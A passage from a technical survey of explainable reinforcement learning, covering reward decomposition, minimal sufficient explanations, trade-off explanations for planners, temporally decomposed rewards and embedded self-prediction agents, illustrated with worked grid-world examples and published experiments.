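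The right simulations don't guarantee a well-founded answer either. In later rounds, one model sometimes removed a car it hadn't tested and based its explanation on that result alone. Gyevnár and colleagues also list incorrect assumptions among the weaknesses that AXIS inherits from its language models.

On the grid, the two most probable paths show that Right is shorter and avoids the forest. A language model given only those paths and asked to justify Up might well write that Up is safer, since safety is a common reason for taking a longer route. That would be true, but it would be a guess, and the model could make the same guess about an agent that went Up because of poor training. A developer can limit such guesses by taking the outcomes and their probabilities from the simulation and using the language model only to phrase them. A program can then check that every outcome and number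 in the answer matches the simulation.

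## Comparing actions by type of reward

Reward decomposition shows whether the trap or the forest matters more to the agent, which outcome probabilities alone don't show. A developer splits the reward into a sum of types, such as goal, trap, forest and steps, and the agent learns a separate action value for each type.

Many reward functions add up several quantities. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward combined more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. An agent normally receives only the total. The paper's method also gives it the separate parts and uses them to explain why it prefers one action to another.

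### The difference for each type

If Q_c is the action value that counts only rewards of type c, the full action value is the sum over all types:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

This holds as long as every Q_c assumes the same future behaviour. The reward difference explanation (RDX) then subtracts the foil's values from the fact's, one type at a time:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, fact) − Q_c(s, foil)

A positive difference is a reason for the agent's choice and a negative one is a reason against it. On the grid, with the user's whole route as the foil, the figures are:

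| Type | Up | Right | Up minus Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10.000 | 8.574 | +1.426 |
| Trap | 0 | −2.853 | +2.853 |
| Forest | −1.500 | 0 | −1.500 |
| Steps | −1.200 | −0.785 | −0.415 |
| Total | 7.300 | 4.936 | +2.364 |

The four differences add up to exactly Up's advantage. Comparing sets of outcomes gave at best "forest" and "trap", without showing how much each mattered, and even a 0.1% risk of a trap on the Up route could remove "trap" from that answer. In the comparison by type of reward, the same risk would lower the trap difference by only 0.02.

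The figures for Right describe the user's whole route, so a developer would have to get them by simulating that route many times, with a simulator that reports each type of reward separately. The differences between the two routes' rewards then explain why one route is better, but they don't add up to the 0.20 gap between the two stored values the agent compared when it chose.

### The smallest set of reasons that settles the choice

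A chart with a dozen bars may be hard to read, unlike one with four. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore select only the most important reasons, which form a minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) with two halves. The calculation starts with d, the total size of the disadvantages. On the grid, d = 1.500 + 0.415 = 1.915.

The positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d. A program can find it by adding advantages from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds d. Here the trap's advantage is the largest, and at 2.853 it exceeds d by itself, so MSX⁺ contains only the trap's advantage. The goal's advantage of 1.426 would not have been enough alone.

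The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why every advantage in the positive half is necessary. The program first computes v, the sum of the positive half without its smallest member. It then looks for the smallest set of disadvantages whose total is greater than v, breaking ties in favor of larger disadvantages. In this example the positive half has only one advantage, so v is zero. Any disadvantage would exceed it, and the program picks the forest. A template could turn the result into "I go Up because the risk of a trap if I go Right outweighs the penalty for crossing the forest."

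Juozapaitis and colleagues address a problem that Lipton left open, which is what to say when several differences favour opposite choices. Their method also improves on the 2009 method of Khan, Poupart and Black, which had a similar notion of a sufficient explanation but assumed that every omitted term had its worst possible value. That assumption makes explanations longer, and the user doesn't see any disadvantages. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the agent's own predictions instead.

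But the selection depends on how the developer divides the reward. Suppose the 20-point trap penalty consisted of 10 points for damage and 10 for repairs. The agent would behave as before, but the advantages would now be goal, damage and repairs, at 1.426 each. No single advantage exceeds 1.915, so the positive half must include two of the three. All pairs have the same total, and the method breaks such ties by "lexicographic ordering", so the choice could be alphabetical. The negative half would still be the forest, but now with good reason, because its 1.500 exceeds either of the two selected advantages alone.

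The goal and trap bars also both reflect the same 14.3% chance of slipping. An agent that slips incurs the 20-point penalty and misses the 10 points it would have earned. A user could easily mistake the two bars for independent arguments.

When the fact is better in every respect, Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both halves are empty. (Their formula for the positive half would return one reason, because it requires a total greater than zero and an empty set has a total of zero.) An empty answer shows that there was no trade-off, but the user may still want to know what the advantage was. For example, if the foil is a single step to the right, the useful answer is that it wastes two steps.

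### How the agent learns the separate values

The differences are only as good as the values behind them. After each step, the agent updates the value for each type with the reward r_c of that type:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

The methods differ only in which next action a′ they use.

| Method | Next action a′ in the update | What the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture) | The best action for that type alone | What each type could earn if the agent ignored all the others |
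| drSARSA (decomposed-reward Sarsa) | The action the agent takes next, including random exploration | The policy the agent follows during training |
| drQ (decomposed-reward Q-learning) | The action with the highest total over all types | The policy the agent follows after training |

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues introduced HRA in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) to help agents learn faster, not to explain their actions. Each type of reward usually depends on only a few features of the state, so its value is easier to learn. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, their agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. They acknowledge that the summed values are "generally not consistent", meaning that an agent that uses them to choose actions may not behave optimally.

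On the grid, HRA would value a step to the right at about 9.2. The goal value would be 10 and the trap value 0, because an agent trained only to reach the goal or only to avoid the trap would turn back and take the safe route. The forest value would also be 0, because an agent trained only to avoid the forest would continue along the wall. The steps value would be about −0.8, because the route along the wall is the quickest. But no single route achieves all four values, and the most the agent can expect after stepping right is 7.10. By the same reasoning, Up gets about 9.0 if its first tile is open ground and a quick finish means turning back, so HRA would choose Right.

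This weakness was known before HRA. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a system in which several subagents, each with its own reward function, send action values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars found that the system reaches a globally optimal policy if each subagent learns by Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action actually taken next, but not if each uses Q-learning independently, as in HRA.

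The Sarsa version is the basis of drSARSA. Its values add up correctly, but they describe an agent that still makes random moves. On the grid, the step penalty for Up would come out above 1.20, because an exploring agent sometimes leaves its route. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration doesn't solve this. An explanation needs accurate values for actions the agent doesn't prefer, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

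With drQ, the agent can explore while learning the values of the policy it will follow later. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from an algorithm for teams of agents and proved that it converges when the values are stored in a table. As in ordinary Q-learning, the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The standard proof covers the total value but not the separate values for each reward type, because the action with the highest total keeps changing early in training. Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that after a finite number of updates, this choice settles enough for each type's value to approach the correct one.

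The theorem doesn't cover neural networks. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes another neural method, RD², that also updates every type towards the jointly best action, so the rule is also used outside work on explanation.

### Two experiments with decomposed rewards

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared neural versions of the three methods in CliffWorld, a small grid with cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), a monster and two treasures worth 1 and 15 points. (The penalty for the monster is 20 points in their text but 2 in a caption.) Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the run. The grid is small enough that they could calculate the true value of each type of reward under an agent's current policy and measure the error in the learned values.

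Over five training runs, drQ and drSARSA both learned the best policy, and their values came very close to the true ones. HRA failed at the task, and its values remained far off. In a cell directly below a treasure, it kept moving into a wall until time ran out.

The separate values show why. HRA's treasure estimate was similar for every action, but its gold estimate was higher for the three actions that didn't end the run. After bumping into the wall, the agent could still fetch the gold or take the treasure, and HRA's total included both in full. Taking the treasure straight away would have ended the run without the gold. Delaying a 15-point treasure by one step reduces its value by only 0.15 points at γ = 0.99, far less than the value added for the 10-point gold bar. The same was true at the next step, so the agent never collected the gold or the treasure.

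Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that explanations from HRA can be misleading. They are misleading as predictions, because a user would expect the agent to go and get the gold. But HRA chooses its actions by adding up these estimates, so it did stay in the corner because of the imaginary gold. Its explanation is sound in the narrow sense that the reasons add up to the agent's preference, and it helped the researchers find the fault.

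Their case against drSARSA is weaker. They say its values can produce counterintuitive explanations, but in CliffWorld drSARSA was about as accurate as drQ, even though the agent was still exploring 10% of the time. The difference between the two methods would probably matter more where a single random move near a hazard does a lot of harm.

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it safely. Landing earns 100 points and crashing loses 100. The agent also loses points for the fuel its main and side engines use, and receives shaping rewards, which a designer adds to guide learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues divided the shaping rewards into four types, for the rocket's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and contact between its legs and the ground.

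The drQ and drSARSA agents landed consistently, but they chose their actions almost entirely for the shaping rewards. Close to the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have been the main reason for their actions, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of speed and distance from the pad. HRA learned to crash, favoring leaving the engines off because ending the run early avoided the penalties for fuel, speed and instability.

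The penalty for crashing hardly influenced the agent's decision to fire the engine. A user who is told "I fired the engine to reduce my speed" may still find this a good reason, since a fast descent is dangerous. A developer would want to know how little the penalty mattered, because an agent that pursues the shaping rewards may behave badly where slowing down does not lead to a safe landing.

Potential-based shaping should not appear in the differences at all. It adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is a score for how promising a state looks. Van Seijen and colleagues note that this bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, provided that Φ is zero when the run ends. This total is the same for every action, so the difference is zero. A large shaping bar therefore means that the bonus is not potential-based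 or that the agent's estimates are wrong.

The separate values also revealed a fault in training. For some rewards that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty, HRA predicted large positive totals. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, which later updates amplified. The fault would have been hard to notice from the combined value alone, because it doesn't show the sign of each part.

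### Trade-offs between whole plans

Reward decomposition compares two actions, but someone has to choose the second one. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020), the planner finds informative alternatives itself and compares them as whole policies. The paper's example is a robot that crosses a building while minimising a weighted sum of travel time, collisions and intrusion into people's offices.

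For each objective, the planner looks for a policy that does noticeably better on that objective at the lowest cost in the others. It solves this problem:

minimise Σ x(s, a) C⁽ⁱ⁾(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) QAᵢ(s, a) ≤ θᵢ

Here x(s, a) is the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, and QAᵢ is the amount each such action adds to objective i. C⁽ⁱ⁾ is the usual weighted cost with very little weight on objective i, and θᵢ is the improved level the planner has to reach. Other constraints make the robot leave each state as often as it enters and limit the policy to one action per state. If no policy improves an objective, the robot can say that its plan is already the best possible for that objective; otherwise, the objectives compete.

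The developer must choose how large an improvement to require. If the target θᵢ is too close to the present level, the alternative may be almost identical to the original plan, and the user may learn nothing from it. If the target is too strict, there may be no plan that meets it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the planner miss the target at a penalty, as long as the alternative is still an improvement.

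The answer follows a template in which the robot says that another plan would improve one thing by a certain amount but make something else worse, and that the improvement isn't worth it. For example, it might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions would rise by 0.4. The robot gives amounts in ordinary units where possible. Intrusiveness has no such unit, so the robot reports how many places it would pass through without intruding and in how many it would be somewhat or very intrusive.

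On the grid, this method would find two foils without the user naming them. As the foil that saves steps, it would offer the route along the wall, which risks a trap. As the foil that avoids the forest, it would offer the 30-step detour, because 18 extra steps reduce the total reward less than the risk of the trap does. A user wondering about either route would get a relevant answer.

Sukkerd and colleagues tested the method with online participants, 99 of whom gave valid answers. Each person received a set of prices for time, collisions and intrusiveness, and judged in three scenarios whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. Everyone saw the plan on a map with its expected values for all three measures. One group also saw one to three alternatives with an explanation of the trade-offs.

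The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the explanations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Sukkerd and colleagues also describe participants who had the explanations as 3.8 times more likely to be right, which confuses odds with probabilities. According to their statistical model, when the plan suited the prices, a typical participant would be right about 68% of the time without explanations and 89% with them. When it didn't, the figures would be about 44% and 75%. Confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4.

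These are large gains, especially for spotting a plan that doesn't match the user's priorities. But the explanations also gave participants other plans to evaluate, while the control group had to imagine them. The result supports showing people good alternatives with their consequences, though it can't separate the effect of the explanatory wording from that of the extra information.

### When the rewards arrive

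Two actions can also differ mainly in when they pay off. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. At γ = 0.95, the action values are 3.26 and 3.52. Listed step by step, they are:

- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
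- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

The drone collects 4 points on either route, so it prefers the coins only because they come sooner. The difference between two action values wouldn't show this.

Their agent predicts a list of rewards, with one entry for each of the next N steps and a final entry for all later steps combined. During training, the first entry moves towards the reward the agent has just received, and the others move towards the next state's predictions, shifted by one place. As in drQ, the next action is the one with the highest total across all entries. For long tasks, each entry can cover several steps, which saves memory but makes the timing less precise.

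Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games. In the run they report scores for, the new agents did slightly better than the originals in all three, and training was about 10% slower. However, the explanations describe the retrained agents, which may not make every decision as the originals did.

In the submarine game Seaquest, they compared firing with doing nothing. The predicted reward came slightly later for doing nothing, and after that the predictions were the same. They infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably fire a moment later. The timing makes it easy to see that this is another foil the agent undoes almost at once. They suggest that such displays could help developers find faults, but they did not test this with users.

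On the grid, splitting by time alone would partly hide the traps. If the agent follows the user's route, the expected reward at the eighth step is +7.58, which combines the goal with the risk of a trap. Splitting by type as well separates them:

| Step on the Right route | Steps | Trap | Goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | −0.500 | 0 | 0 | −0.500 |
| 6 | −0.100 | −1.000 | 0 | −1.100 |
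| 7 | −0.095 | −0.950 | 0 | −1.045 |
| 8 | −0.090 | −0.903 | +8.574 | +7.581 |

Ruggeri and colleagues combine the two splits in this way. In their taxi task, the taxi prefers going south over going east to refuel, and the split rewards show that safety isn't the reason. Both routes have similar expected penalties for running out of fuel, but the eastern route has a lower expected reward because it is longer and includes refuelling.

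As with the belief maps of Yau and colleagues, the action value is the sum of expected occurrences multiplied by their rewards, but here the sum is over events. The events must cover every case without overlapping, and each must have a fixed reward.

An expected total doesn't show how likely a loss is or how large it would be. The trap's −2.85 on the Right route comes from a 14.3% chance of losing 20 points. A 0.143% chance of losing 2,000 points would give the same bar, and so would a certain loss of 2.85, though most people would see these as very different prospects. A system that stores the events can report the probability along with the expected loss, such as "a 14% chance of a trap, which counts for 2.85 points against going Right".

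### Where the types come from

If the agent's only reward comes at the end, as in a game that it wins or loses, the decomposition has just one component, which is the ordinary action value. Even when the reward has several parts, someone has to define them before training, as Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. An agent trained only on the total reward would have to be retrained.

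Language models may make it easier to split a reward into components. In TalkToAgent, Kim and colleagues give a language model the code of an existing reward function and ask it to return the components separately, with a short name for each. A developer can check that the components add up to the original reward by running both versions on the same states. The names are harder to check, because the sum would still be correct if a component called "stability" measured something that an operator of the water tanks might call by another name.

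The bars also don't show which part of the situation produced them. If there are several traps, a large trap bar doesn't show which one is responsible. Lu and colleagues train a filter for each type of reward to keep as little of the state as possible while still letting the system predict that reward. In the Atari game Gopher, for instance, the separate rewards for hitting the gopher and filling its holes should depend on different parts of the screen. Towers and colleagues use a saliency map for each predicted reward. In Breakout, the map for the next reward highlighted the ball, and the map for a reward 40 steps away gave more weight to the bricks.

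*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses the separate values to change what an agent does. It multiplies each type by an adjustable weight before adding them up, so a developer can change the agent's priorities after training. Changing the weights shows only how the agent would act on the values it has already learned, not what it would have learned with different priorities. On the grid, for example, the agent would still go Up if the trap's weight were set to zero. The stored values for both first steps are based on the agent taking the safe route afterwards, so the trap contributes nothing to either. But an agent trained without the trap penalty would go Right, for an expected 7.79 against 7.30 for Up.

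Saulières counts 31 works that explain single actions by expected outcomes, of which 10 describe those outcomes as rewards and 16 as states. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches by adding reward bars to summaries of an agent's behaviour in decisive states, and tests the combination on users. All these methods rely on the agent's separate predictions adding up to its preference. If the agent combines them non-linearly, subtracting them type by type no longer gives the correct weights, and the minimal sufficient explanation must be calculated differently.

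## Agents built to choose by the consequences they report

Reward decomposition explains a choice using the same parts that the agent added up to make it. A roll-out follows the agent's policy, but its outcomes come from a simulator, and the agent may never have taken them into account. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, raise this objection to the 2018 method of van der Waa and colleagues, and add that running a simulation when the user asks can be impractical or impossible. They propose an agent that predicts consequences in terms people understand and chooses its actions from those predictions alone.

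### True of the world or true of the agent

Lin and colleagues explain a preference with two lists. For each feature of the future, such as the number of forest tiles, Δ is the predicted amount under the fact minus the predicted amount under the foil, and W is the weight of that difference. The explanation is sound if

Q(s, fact) − Q(s, foil) = Σ Wᵢ Δᵢ

so that the reasons add up exactly to the agent's own preference.

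An unsound answer can still be true. Suppose developers trained an agent on an earlier map of the grid, which had a long detour on the right but no traps. The present grid has traps on the right and no detour. The agent can't turn back after stepping right, and it still values that route as if it took 40 steps, at 10 − 4 = 6.00. It values Up at 7.30, so it goes Up.

| Answer to "Why Up rather than Right?" | About the present grid | About the agent |
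|---|---|---|
| "Going right has a 14% risk of a trap" (from a simulation) | True | Wrong, because its values include no traps |
| "Going right takes 40 steps" (from the agent's values) | Wrong, because the route takes 8 | True |

Removing the traps would not change what this agent does. As with Yau and colleagues' blackjack agent, the simulation is useful to someone who wants to know what will happen, but a developer needs the agent's own values.

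The equation alone is a weak test of soundness. The simulated difference in trap risk is −0.143, and multiplying it by a weight of about −9.1 gives the agent's preference of 1.30. Anyone could pick such a weight afterwards to make the explanation pass. The definition is a meaningful test only if both the differences and the weights come from the calculation that produced the choice.

Van der Waa and colleagues offered expected consequences both as information and as an argument for why the agent behaves as it does. The objection defeats only the argument. A passenger who wants to know when a taxi will arrive needs an accurate forecast, whether or not the taxi's policy used one. Ruggeri and colleagues supply such forecasts for a finished policy, which they treat as a black box. With 10 units of fuel, their taxi will probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5. With 9 units, it will probably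 refuel first, delaying the pickup to step 18 or later. A passenger can plan around this without knowing how the policy acquired that threshold.

Forecasts are judged by their accuracy, and they can be wrong. Ruggeri and colleagues found that the forecast errors were mostly underestimates, because the predictions start at zero and errors at short horizons carry over to longer ones. A predicted risk is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

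Even a perfect simulation can differ from the information the agent based its choices on. Yau and colleagues trained an agent on Cart Pole, a task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The task involves no chance, so a repeated simulation always follows the same path. But the agent received only coarse readings of the cart and pole, and its stored expectations covered a much wider range of futures.

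Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that around 70% of everyday explanations refer to intentions. If so, people will probably hear any reply to "why?" as the agent's reason for acting. A system that has only a simulation could avoid this misunderstanding by presenting the simulated outcome as a forecast ("if I went right, this would probably happen").

### Predictions that the agent has to use

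The design of Lin and colleagues starts from features that a person defines. A feature is a number that the program can read off at each step, such as 1 when the agent enters a forest tile and 0 otherwise. A general value function (GVF) predicts the feature's future total under a given policy:

Q_F(s, a) = expected value of F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + …

This is an action value with a feature in place of the reward. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as a lander's vertical speed, the feature can be the change at each step, so that at γ = 1 the changes add up to the total future change.

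With γ = 1 and an agent that can't turn back, correct predictions for the grid would be:

| Feature | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1 | 0.857 |
| Falls into a trap | 0 | 0.143 |
| Forest tiles | 3 | 0 |
| Steps | 12 | 7.85 |

Predictions like these don't explain anything by themselves, since the agent might ignore them. Lin and colleagues therefore make them the only route to the action value, in what they call the embedded self-prediction (ESP) model:

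Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The agent learns a combining function, C, which receives no information about the state except the predictions. On the grid, C could multiply the four rows by 10, −20, −0.5 and −0.1 and add the results, which gives 7.30 and 4.94. With those fixed weights, the model is the same as reward decomposition.

A learned C is useful when no fixed weights would work. In a strategy game, for instance, damage to a base matters more when the base is about to fall, and further damage doesn't matter once the base is destroyed. Lin and colleagues use a neural network for C, so the effect of one prediction can depend on the others.

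### Training in a circle

The predictions describe what will happen under the agent's policy, the policy follows from the action values, and the action values come from the predictions. Each part therefore changes while the others are learning from it. The training algorithm, ESP-DQN, keeps this under control with a second copy of both networks that stays fixed for a while:

1. The agent acts, mostly by its current values and sometimes at random, and stores each step with its reward r and its features F.
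2. For a stored step, the fixed copy picks the best next action a′ in the next state s′.
3. The prediction network moves towards F + γQ_F(s′, a′), using the fixed copy's prediction.
4. The combining network moves towards r + γQ(s′, a′), using the fixed copy's value.
5. After K updates, the algorithm replaces the fixed copy with the current networks.

The fourth step does not change the prediction network. If it did, the agent could improve its action values by distorting the predictions, and the output labelled "forest tiles" might come to measure something else.

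Lin and colleagues prove that a version with tables in place of networks converges. This version rounds the predictions and uses the result to look up the action value. Besides the usual conditions for Q-learning, convergence requires the features to be informative enough, which they call Bellman sufficiency. This means that if two actions lead to the same table entry after a one-step update of their predictions, their action values must also be equal after a one-step update.

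Suppose the grid agent had only two features, steps and forest tiles, and rounded both to whole numbers. A safe 8-step route worth 9.20 and the 8-step route past the traps, worth 4.94, would then share an entry, so no amount of training could give them different values.

The proof works one interval of K updates at a time. While the copy is fixed, the predictions settle near their one-step update. Once they are close enough, the table entries stop changing, and the action values settle too. Each interval then amounts to one round of value iteration, a standard planning method, with an error of at most ε. An older result limits the eventual loss from such errors to

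2γε / (1 − γ)²

The gap between the best policy and any worse one has a minimum size, so a small enough ε forces the agent to find the best policy. The policy then stops changing, and the agent's predictions about it become as accurate as required.

This guarantee is reassuring about the design but is little evidence of how it performs in practice. At γ = 0.99, the value used for Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, the loss can be 19,800 times ε, so the guarantee may need a very long interval. Lin and colleagues don't know whether the guarantee holds when K is 1.

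One of the proof's assumptions also needs loosening. It requires that a small enough change to any possible prediction leaves the table entry the same, but this fails at the boundaries between entries whenever predictions are rounded into more than one entry. The argument seems to need only that the predictions stay away from those boundaries.

### Dividing a preference between features

When C is a weighted sum, each feature's contribution is its weight times its difference. When C is non-linear, a feature has no single weight because its effect depends on the other features, so Lin and colleagues adapt integrated gradients. This method, published by Sundararajan and colleagues in 2017, measures how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output, compared with a baseline input. Lin and colleagues use the foil as the baseline.

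The method moves in a straight line from the foil's predictions to the fact's, and averages the slope of C along the way:

θᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ (x_foil + t(x_fact − x_foil)) dt

The contribution of feature i is θᵢ × Δᵢ. With the exact integral, the contributions sum to the total change in C along the line, which equals the preference. Lin and colleagues approximate the integral in 30 steps, so their sum is very close but not exact.

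For a worked example, suppose the agent carries a parcel worth 10 points on arrival. Each forest tile takes half a point off its value, and a parcel that never arrives is worth nothing. With p for the chance of arrival and f for the number of forest tiles,

C(p, f) = p × (10 − 0.5f)

Up has p = 1 and f = 3, for a value of 8.5. This version of Right is more dangerous than the usual one, with p = 0.6 and f = 0, for a value of 6.0, so the preference for Up is 2.5.

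Along the line, f rises from 0 to 3, so the slope for p falls from 10 to 8.5 and averages 9.25. Meanwhile, p rises from 0.6 to 1, so the slope for f falls from −0.3 to −0.5 and averages −0.4.

| Feature | Up minus Right | Average slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival | +0.4 | 9.25 | +3.70 |
| Forest tiles | +3 | −0.40 | −1.20 |
| Total | | | +2.50 |

Using the slopes at only one end of the line would not have worked. The slopes at the foil give 4.0 − 0.9 = 3.1, and the slopes at the fact give 3.4 − 1.5 = 1.9.

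Other methods besides integrated gradients also give contributions that sum to 2.5. Changing the chance of arrival first and the forest second gives +4.0 and −1.5, while the opposite order gives +3.4 and −0.9. Both pairs are sound, so soundness fixes the total but leaves some choice in how to divide it. The straight line used by integrated gradients treats the features evenly, which is a reasonable convention, but it passes through combinations that neither route produces, such as an 80% chance of arrival with one and a half forest tiles. A neural network may give odd outputs for combinations absent from its training, which would affect the contributions.

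Lin and colleagues shorten long explanations by applying the minimal sufficient explanation to these contributions. In the parcel example, the chance of arrival is enough, since its contribution of 3.70 exceeds the disadvantages' total of 1.20. The original method also presented disadvantages, but their version keeps only the advantages, so the short explanation would leave out the forest, which still appears in the full chart.

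### Lander, pole and strategy game

Lin and colleagues tested the model on three tasks and trained each kind of agent ten times. In Lunar Lander, the features included changes in distance, speed and tilt, the use of each engine, and whether the rocket landed safely. In Cart Pole, the features described the position and speed of the cart and the pole. The third task was Tug of War, which the researchers built inside StarCraft II. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers in an upper or a lower lane, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. One agent for this game had 17 features, mostly damage to each base by each type of soldier, and another had 131.

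Two ordinary agents served as baselines for the ESP agents. One had the same network structure but no training on the features, and the other had only the combining network, fed with the raw state. In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, all the agents reached statistically indistinguishable scores after about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did as well as the ordinary ones or better, and the one with 17 features won almost every game against its training opponent. The ordinary agent with the same 17-number bottleneck never learned to play, so training on the features seems to have made it possible to learn with that bottleneck.

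To check the predictions, Lin and colleagues ran simulations from states that each agent reached, trying every available action. The average error was small by the end of training in all three tasks. In Cart Pole it rose sharply before it fell, because early in training the agent dropped the pole at once, which was easy to predict. Individual predictions could still be absurd. The Tug of War agent with 131 features sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving soldiers.

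The case studies also revealed faults in the agents' choices. In one Cart Pole state, the cart was near the right edge and the agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. The researchers then mirrored the state by reversing the sign of every number. The agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the nearby edge, this time mainly because of the pole's angle. It had not learned how much the left edge mattered, presumably because it had rarely been there. The wrong action alone would have revealed a fault. The explanation helped to locate it, but only after the researchers had thought to mirror the state.

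In a Tug of War game against an unfamiliar opponent, the agent faced a large attack in the lower lane. It had enough money to defend, but it added only one building there and lost the base. The largest contribution to its preference for this action over buying more buildings in that lane was the damage it expected to do later in the upper lane. The contributions also showed that the agent had predicted the benefit of a stronger defence, but its optimistic prediction for the upper lane outweighed that benefit. Lin and colleagues found that its training opponent had probably never beaten it with such an attack, and they suggested training against more varied opponents.

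A simulation could have forecast the loss of the base, but it could not have shown that the agent was saving its money for the upper lane. The example supports the argument for soundness when the aim is to repair an agent. But the researchers chose a small set of cases and interpreted them with expert knowledge of the games. They left user studies to later work.

### Predictors beside the policy

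Not every developer can rebuild an agent around its explanations. Alabdulkarim and colleagues, in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy as it is and train extra models on the same experience. Each model, called an influence predictor, covers one source of reward c:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The absolute value makes penalties positive, so the predictor measures how strongly a source of reward affects a state, whether the effect is good or bad.

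To answer a question, the system runs the agent's course and the one the user forces in a simulator or a learned model of the world. It averages each predictor's output over the states of each course and assigns each influence to the course where it is stronger, leaving out those of similar strength in both. A template then produces a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". In complicated tasks, the comparison covers only the action and the five steps after it.

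The maximum in the formula is a problem because it assumes that the next action is the one that brings the most of this reward, so a trap predictor estimates what would happen if the agent were trying to reach a trap. If no tile were slippery, the Right route would be safe, and the agent would take it for a total of 9.20. Beside a trap, the predictor would still give 20, because one possible step leads into the trap. The answer would then present the danger as a consequence of the agent's choice, although the risk was zero. The predictor measures how close the danger is, and its output is the same whether the chance of slipping is 5% or zero.

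Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors match the policy. In a small grid world with one goal and one kind of dangerous object, they subtracted each action's negative influence from its positive influence and picked the action with the highest score. This was the agent's own action 72% of the time, so the highest-scoring action differed from the agent's in more than a quarter of cases. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence was above a threshold, and these states covered at least a fifth of the grid. A classifier trained to predict the agent's action from the influences reached 76% across all states. An ESP agent can't show this kind of mismatch, because it chooses only by the consequences it reports.

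The second test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft, with 15 predictors for things such as collecting wood or losing health. Over nine runs, the combined influences differed from the agent's own values by only 3.13% on average. The predictors in this test used a different algorithm and learned from the actions the agent took, which probably explains much of the closer match. But all nine runs used one agent on one map. They also followed the agent's own choices, so they provide little evidence about the alternatives it rejected, which a contrastive answer also depends on.

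The method cannot reduce the agent's performance, and people in a later comparison found its sentences easy to use. But its answers combine a simulation with predictors that only partly reflect the policy, so the answers are not sound as Lin and colleagues define the term.

### The price of a sound answer

Saulières separates intrinsic explanations, where the model can be interpreted by itself, from post-hoc ones, which come after training. An ESP agent falls between the two. A user can see which predictions drove a choice and by how much, but the agent still relies on two neural networks, and the user can't tell from either why it made a particular prediction. A developer who already has a working agent must train a new one to get these explanations, which then describe the new agent, as with the Atari agents of Towers and colleagues.

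Someone must also supply the features. Lin and colleagues argue that this is worth the effort because the alternative is a picture of what the network responded to, and because many tasks already have suitable quantities in their state or reward. They took their features for Lunar Lander and Cart Pole from these sources. Leaving out an important feature may lower the agent's score, which would warn the developer. But the score may not fall if another feature can take the missing feature's place. Without a trap feature, for example, the grid agent could still avoid the Right route because it predicts a lower chance of reaching the goal that way. Its explanation would be sound, but it would cite only the goal, so the user would not learn about the traps.

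A sound answer may also miss what the user meant to ask. Like belief maps, the predictions assume that the agent follows its own policy after the first action, so a user who meant the entire route along the wall still needs a simulation of that route.

Finally, a sound explanation can still rest on false beliefs. The agent trained on the old map could give a sound explanation that predicts 40 steps. Where a simulator exists, a developer can run both actions under the agent's policy and compare the results with the predictions, as Lin and colleagues did to measure average error. In the state in question, the simulation would take 8 steps where the agent predicted 40. The user would then know why the agent went Up and that its reason was out of date.

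## Tracing consequences through a causal model

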